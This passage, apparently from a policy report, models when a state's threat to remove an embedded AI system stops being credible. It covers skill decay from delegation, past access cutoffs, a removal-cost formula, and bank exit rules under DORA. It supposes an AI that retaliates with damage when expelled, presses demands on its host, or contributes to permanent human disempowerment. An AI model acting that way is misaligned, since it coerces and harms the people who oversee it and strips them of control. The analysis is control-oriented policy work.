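The first term is learning, which depends on how much work people still do, 1 − x, and on how much skill they already have, because building on existing knowledge is easier. The constant e, set at 0.01, allows for training from scratch. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants a and b set the rates of learning and forgetting.

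People delegate more when the AI's ability, A, exceeds their own skill, and when others around them delegate:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g(A − s) + m × x]

g and m measure how strongly people respond to those two influences. Together the equations produce a loop in which people give more work to a better AI, practise less and lose skill, which makes the AI look even better by comparison.

In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's ability was below 0.80. Skill settled at about 0.59 when the AI's ability was 0.85, and at 0.16 when it was 0.90. Park and colleagues therefore place a threshold near 0.85, where a small improvement in the AI causes a large loss of skill. They caution that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which follows from the form of the equations and has not been observed.

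Even the decay rates are uncertain. The table lists the four cases they are based on and, for each, how long people would take to lose half the skill if they stopped practising and kept forgetting at the fitted rate.

| Setting | Loss used to fit the model | Time to lose half | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% after four sessions | About 15 sessions | They were learning the material, not losing an old skill |
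| Polish colonoscopy | 21% in 12 weeks | About 8 months | Doctors still worked without AI on many days |
| Drivers using satellite navigation | About 30% in three years | About 6 years | The loss is inferred from a correlation |
| Airline pilots using autopilot | 38% in about 20 years | About 29 years | It treats the share who failed a test as the loss of skill |

AI assisted only about 53% of the colonoscopies that the Polish researchers counted after its introduction, but the colonoscopy rate is calculated as if doctors had delegated everything. The evidence from pilots is more encouraging for a host, since they kept their manual flying skills well and lost skill mainly in the mental tasks that automation had taken over completely. Judging by these cases, a tax office might lose half of its skill in less than a year or keep most of it for decades.

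Park and colleagues' most alarming claim is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, but their own equation implies a much faster recovery. They base the claim on a timescale of 1/(a × e), or 100/a, which assumes that recovery continues at its slow initial rate. Once the AI is gone, x is zero and each bit of regained skill speeds up the next. Solving the equation gives about 4.6/a to get from no skill to half. Their sensitivity test is also inconsistent with the 1/(a × e) timescale, because cutting e from 0.25 to 0.01 made recovery 2.8 times as long rather than 25 times.

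The length of 4.6/a in years depends on a, the pace of learning, which nobody seems to have measured for trained adults. Park and colleagues fitted a value of 0.013 to national school mathematics scores, which would mean about 350 years if it is a yearly rate. But a country's average score changes much more slowly than the skill of one assessor on a retraining course. Whatever the value of a, reaching 90% of full skill takes about three times as long from nothing as from half, so a host that keeps some competence recovers much sooner.

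Keeping that competence takes a lot of practice. In the simulations, with the AI's ability at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks by hand raised their long-run skill from 0.16 to 0.31. They had to do 40% by hand to keep slightly more than half of full skill.

A host can also lose its fallback when skilled staff leave, even if nobody forgets anything. If 10% of the remaining assessors leave each year and the tax office replaces none of them, half are gone in under seven years. If the skill of those who stay also fades by half in six years, the office loses half its combined capacity in just over three, and layoffs would speed up the loss further.

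### When access ended overnight

Sudden bans instead test how well people cope before they have had time to retrain or find a proper substitute. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy until late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and estimated that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered.

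Use of tools for evading internet blocks rose during the recovery, so some programmers probably regained access to ChatGPT. The recovery therefore doesn't show that they had learned to work without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered far more programmers and found that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less routine work. These mixed results make the 50% fall a fragile estimate. ChatGPT had also been public for only four months, which left little time for programmers to lose skills or for firms to reorganise around it.

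The United States caused a broader interruption on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to Harris and Cho, and restored them after the government lifted the restriction on 30 June. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what customers did in those 18 days or how quickly they adapted.

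Even a careful study might have found little disruption. Anthropic had released the models on 9 June, so customers had had only three days to build on them, and the order did not cover older Claude models. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. The Pentagon staff who went back to spreadsheets in the spring had used Claude for much longer, and they could still do the work by hand, though more slowly. A host would learn more about its position by switching off an AI that its tax office had used for several years, while people who remembered the old procedures still worked there.

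## An estimate of when the threat becomes hollow

A host could estimate when its threat to remove the AI would become hollow if it knew how long removal would take and how much of the work its people could do in the meantime. The estimate below is this report's own illustration. Most of its inputs are assumptions, so its dates are not forecasts, but the arithmetic shows which inputs matter most.

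### The formula and three cases

The simplest version needs five quantities. Some of the letters had other meanings in earlier examples.

- s is the share of state functions, by value, that run on the AI.
- V is the yearly value of all state functions.
- T is the number of years that removal takes.
- q is the part of each function that the fallback delivers in the meantime.
- k is the cost of moving every state function from the AI to something else.

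During the removal the host loses whatever service the fallback cannot deliver, and it also pays for the migration. The price of removal is therefore

R = s × (V × T × (1 − q) + k)

The threat is hollow once R exceeds L, the loss the host expects from keeping the AI. That happens when the AI's share passes

L / (V × T × (1 − q) + k)

Suppose V is 100 billion dollars a year, k is 10 billion and L is 8 billion. The AI starts with 5% of state functions, and its share doubles every six months. Removal takes 0.6 years, as it did at the Pentagon, and the fallback delivers 80% of the service. If the AI ran all state functions, removing it would cost 22 billion, with 12 billion in lost service and 10 billion in migration. At the starting share, removal would cost 1.1 billion. The cost passes L when the share reaches 36%, which takes just under three doublings, or about 17 months.

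The other two cases have a weaker fallback, and one of them also has a slower removal.

| | Strong fallback | Weak fallback | Weak fallback, slow removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.6 years | 0.6 years | 3 years |
| q | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R at the start | 1.1 billion | 2.9 billion | 12.5 billion |
| Share at which the threat is hollow | 36% | 14% | 3% |
| Time until then | 17 months | 9 months | Hollow from the start |

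With the slow removal, the host's threat became hollow about four months before the AI handled 5% of state functions, when most officials would still have thought of the AI as an experiment.

### Which inputs rest on a case

The removal time of 0.6 years comes from the Pentagon, which had several rival models to choose from. The formula is harsher than the Pentagon's experience because it assumes that the host switches the AI off on the first day and gets each function back only at the end, whereas the Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements. If functions came back at a steady rate, the host would lose half as much service, and the threat with a strong fallback would last 20 months instead of 17. If the AI kept working until each replacement was ready, the host's only loss would be the expense of migration, and the threat would last 24 months. This last estimate suits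 a dispute over terms, but in an emergency the host would have to accept the larger loss that the formula assumes.

The three-year removal time is an assumption. Bulgaria and Finland took less time to load a nuclear fuel that already existed for their reactors, while most efforts to remove Huawei equipment take longer.

Nobody has measured q for a whole state. In the invented benefits office that handled 3,000 claims a day with AI and 400 without it, q would be 0.13. V and k are round numbers, and only their size relative to L affects the date. A country ten times as large would therefore have the same date if its L were also ten times as large. L is a judgement about failures that have not happened yet.

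The six-month doubling time is also assumed, but there is some evidence to compare it with. Tuominen (2026) of the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, reports in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* that cloud services rose from around 4% of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025. That is a doubling roughly every 23 months. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude wrote doubled about every three months, if the "low single-digit" starting figure was 3%. Six months falls between these two doubling times, although neither measures a share of state functions.

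### Which input moves the date most

The table shows what happens to the 17 months of the strong-fallback case when one input changes and the rest stay the same.

| Input and its starting value | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the AI's share, 6 months | 9 months | 34 months |
| L, 8 billion | 11 months | 23 months |
| Starting share, 5% | 23 months | 11 months |
| T, V or the missing part of the service (1 − q) | 20 months | 13 months |
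| k, 10 billion | 19 months | 14 months |

The estimate depends most on how quickly the AI becomes embedded. If it spread as slowly as cloud services did in banks, the threat would become hollow after five and a half years. If it spread as quickly as AI did among Anthropic's programmers, that would take about nine months.

The inputs are not equally uncertain, although halving and doubling them treats them as if they were. Removal took the Pentagon seven months, but BT took almost six years to remove its 5G radio equipment. If removal took six years, the threat would become hollow in under two months even with the strong fallback. L is even less certain. If it were 0.8 billion, the threat would be hollow from the start, and if it were 80 billion, the threat would stay believable even with the AI running everything. The pace therefore determines how long the host has only if removal time,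 fallback and expected harm leave it any time.

It is also doubtful that L would stay fixed as the AI's role grows, since an AI that runs more of the state can do more damage. If L grew in proportion to the AI's share, it would be 160 billion times s. R would be 22 billion times s with a strong fallback, 58 billion times s with a weak one, and 250 billion times s with a weak fallback and slow removal. The threat would then never become hollow in the first two cases and would always be hollow in the third, regardless of how fast the AI spread.

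The truth may lie in between. Suppose L only doubles when the AI's share quadruples. With a strong fallback the threat still never becomes hollow, and with a weak one it lasts 18 months instead of nine. If a host hands over paperwork first and the power grid last, the danger might even grow faster than the share. But the threat depends on the harm ministers expect, and a few quiet years could lead them to expect less while the real danger was rising.

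### Fading skills, retaliation and a worse replacement

People start to forget a job only after they stop doing it, so the functions that the AI took over most recently have the strongest fallback. If the AI's share doubles every D months, and the fallback for each function halves every H months after the handover, the average fallback is

H / (H + D)

of its original level. The fastest loss of skill in the earlier comparison, from colonoscopy, halves skill in about eight months. With D at six months, q falls from 0.8 to 0.46, and the threat lasts between 11 and 12 months instead of 17. If skills fade as slowly as they seem to among drivers who use satellite navigation, it lasts 16 months. At the rate for airline pilots, the date hardly changes.

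Fading skills also reduce the benefit of slower adoption. If the share doubles every 12 months, the threat lasts 34 months when people keep their skills, but only 20 when they lose them at the colonoscopy rate. Halving the pace therefore gains the host 17 months if skills last but only about eight if they fade, because slower adoption gives people more time to forget.

The formula leaves out how well the replacement works. Suppose it is permanently 2% worse at the same job. A state run entirely on AI would then lose 2 billion a year, or 40 billion in present value at 5% interest. This is nearly twice the 22 billion that switching would cost with a strong fallback, and the threat would become hollow after eight months instead of 17. If a rival closed the gap after two years, the threat would last almost 16 months. A small but lasting difference in quality can therefore matter more than the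 disruption of switching.

Retaliation adds a further term, F, the damage that the host expects expulsion to provoke:

R = s × (V × T × (1 − q) + k) + F

If the departing AI has a one in ten chance of doing 20 billion of damage, F is 2 billion and the threat becomes hollow after 15 months. If F reaches 8 billion, the threat is hollow at any share, even if the AI does almost nothing for the state. F would probably grow as the AI gained access to more systems. Damage that the AI would do anyway belongs in L, where it strengthens the case for removal.

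### Where the formula gives the wrong answer

Governments sometimes carry out a threat even at a loss. If backing down would cost the host's government 8 billion, for example because it had bound itself by law, its threat would stay credible for 23 months instead of 17 in the case with a strong fallback. Lobbying by the few organisations that would bear the cost of the threat being carried out can make it hollow sooner than estimated.

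A partial removal may be enough. Suppose the AI runs 40% of state functions, so that full removal would cost 8.8 billion with a strong fallback, more than L. If a tenth of its work, such as controlling the power grid, accounts for 70% of the expected harm, the host can remove it from that work alone for about 0.9 billion and avoid 5.6 billion of harm. A threat of partial removal therefore stays believable long after the threat of full removal has become hollow. Afterwards, though, the AI would be more secure in its remaining work, because removing it from the rest would cost 7.9 billion and avoid only 2.4 billion of harm.

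Some harms could exceed any cost of removal. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as a state in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it. A minister who saw a 1% chance of such an outcome, and valued the harm at 30 trillion, would put L at 300 billion. R cannot exceed 250 billion in the case with slow removal, so the minister would favour removal at any share.

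If most of an L that large is harm the minister expects however the AI behaves, the host should expel the AI immediately. But an AI that faces expulsion whatever it does has no reason to behave well. Other ministers may also reject the estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves stress that evidence of serious harm does not establish a permanent catastrophe, because each step between the two needs its own argument.

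The formula can also make a slow removal look more useful than it is. If the AI runs 75% of state functions and works until the last day of a three-year phase-out, the host pays only the migration bill of 7.5 billion, which is less than L. But if the 8 billion of harm is spread evenly over ten years, the phase-out avoids only the last seven years' share, 5.6 billion. In a crisis, most of the harm might come in the first weeks, and the phase-out would avoid almost none of it.

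### What exit rules for banks have achieved

Financial regulators have tried to stop dependence on suppliers from reaching this point. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and most other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or harming its customers. It must test its exit plan and identify another supplier or a way to bring the work back in-house. The contract must oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

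Banks started from a weak position. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions that large banks had outsourced to external suppliers were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. The banks therefore had no easy alternative to their current supplier for about 78% of the critical functions they had outsourced externally. The figures come from the banks' own registers for the end of 2023.

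For most functions, replacing a supplier or taking the work back in-house is possible but difficult, because it takes time and money. According to another ECB newsletter, banks could not substitute the supplier in around 5% of critical external contracts and could not take back the work in around 20%.

The rules have not visibly changed this so far. In its annual report on supervision in 2025, the ECB writes that the first data collected under DORA again showed that services were hard to replace or bring back in-house. Tuominen adds that some banks are behind in renegotiating contracts and planning for continuity. One year is a short time to judge by, and dependence might have grown faster without the rules. But a legal duty to be able to leave does not make a firm able to do so. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a similar warning from the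 company Copla, that a firm can have every right to end a contract and still be stuck in practice.

DORA also lets regulators themselves threaten a supplier with removal. As a last resort, they can order firms to stop using a critical technology supplier that has not dealt with identified risks. They must first consider whether the order would endanger a firm's operations despite the firm's efforts to avoid disruption, and they must give firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. A supplier that is harder to replace therefore faces a weaker threat, as Huawei would under the EU's flexible telecom deadline. Under DORA, however, a regulator no longer has this reason to hesitate if a bank has a working exit plan.

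### What keeps the threat believable, and what it costs

Suppose the AI now runs 30% of state functions, which are worth 30 billion dollars a year, and the fallback is weak. R is 17.4 billion dollars and L is 8 billion dollars, so the threat is already hollow. Most of the measures below lower R, but their costs differ greatly.

A second system makes it faster to remove the AI. If another AI already does some of the same live work and can take over the rest in about five weeks, R falls to 5.4 billion, and the threat stays believable until the AI's share reaches 44% instead of 14%. The saving of 12 billion is worth about 0.6 billion a year at 5% interest, or 2% of the value of the AI's work. A second system that costs less than that per year is worth buying if the host would otherwise have to give in to the AI's demands.

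It may also be worth the money for other reasons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, told Vincent that obtaining several models was his "number one idea", because the leading model changes so often that a single supplier could fall behind. The ECB's non-binding guide for banks (2025) recommends ways to survive the sudden failure of a cloud service. According to PayTechLaw's *ECB Guide on Cloud Outsourcing*, these include using multiple providers and spreading data centres across locations. Spreading data centres would not help the host of a sheltered AI, because the same AI would run in all of them.

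Trained staff raise q, but keeping everyone in practice is expensive. If doing a fifth of the work by hand raised q by 0.15, as much as it raised skill in the simulations by Park and colleagues, R would fall by 2.7 billion. Park and colleagues estimate that productivity drops by about 20% on practice days. With one practice day in five, the host would lose 4% of the AI's work, or 1.2 billion a year, which would use up the whole saving in a little over two years. The cost could be much higher, because the benefits office would process 87% fewer claims on a day without AI. At that rate, practice across the whole state would cost about 5 billion a year.

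The host would do better to train people during quiet periods for the few functions whose interruption would do the most damage. Park and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator, which recommends more manual flying during cruise, when pilots have little else to do.

A host can measure T and q by rehearsing the removal. Switching the AI off everywhere for a week would cost just under 0.5 billion. If what the host learned cut the removal time from 0.6 to 0.4 years, R would fall by 4.8 billion, enough to pay for about ten such weeks. A host could start with one region, since a rehearsal can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. Tuominen reports that IT changes were the root cause of 38% of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025. DORA already makes the most important banks take some of this risk by requiring them to let outside experts attack their live systems at least once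 every three years.

A cap on the AI's share limits the cost of lost service and migration, but the host gives up the benefits of wider use. If the AI does its work 10% better than the alternative, limiting it to 14% of state functions instead of 30% costs 1.6 billion a year, more than twice what the second system is worth. The host also has to know the AI's share before it can cap it. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of all their technology contracts and mark the ones that support critical functions, and a similar register of AI uses would be cheap.

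Setting aside money for the migration, 3 billion in this example, prevents the kind of delay that American carriers suffered while they waited for federal money. If the AI were already off, each month of waiting would cost 2 billion in lost service. The reserve does not reduce R, because the host pays for the migration either way. It costs little to hold because it earns interest, and it could also compensate the hospitals and agencies that would otherwise lobby against expulsion.

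As long as moving all state functions would cost 10 billion (k) and L is 8 billion, none of these measures makes the threat believable at every share of functions the AI might run. Even if service never stopped, the threat would be hollow once the AI ran more than 80% of state functions. The host also has to make migration cheaper, for example by making the AI document its procedures and store data in formats that other systems can read. DORA requires suppliers' contracts to guarantee the return of data in an easily accessible format. If such rules halved k to 5 billion, a host with a second system could let the AI run 62% of state functions, instead of 44%, before the threat became hollow. But the rules would slow each new use of the AI, and officials in a hurry would be tempted to waive them.
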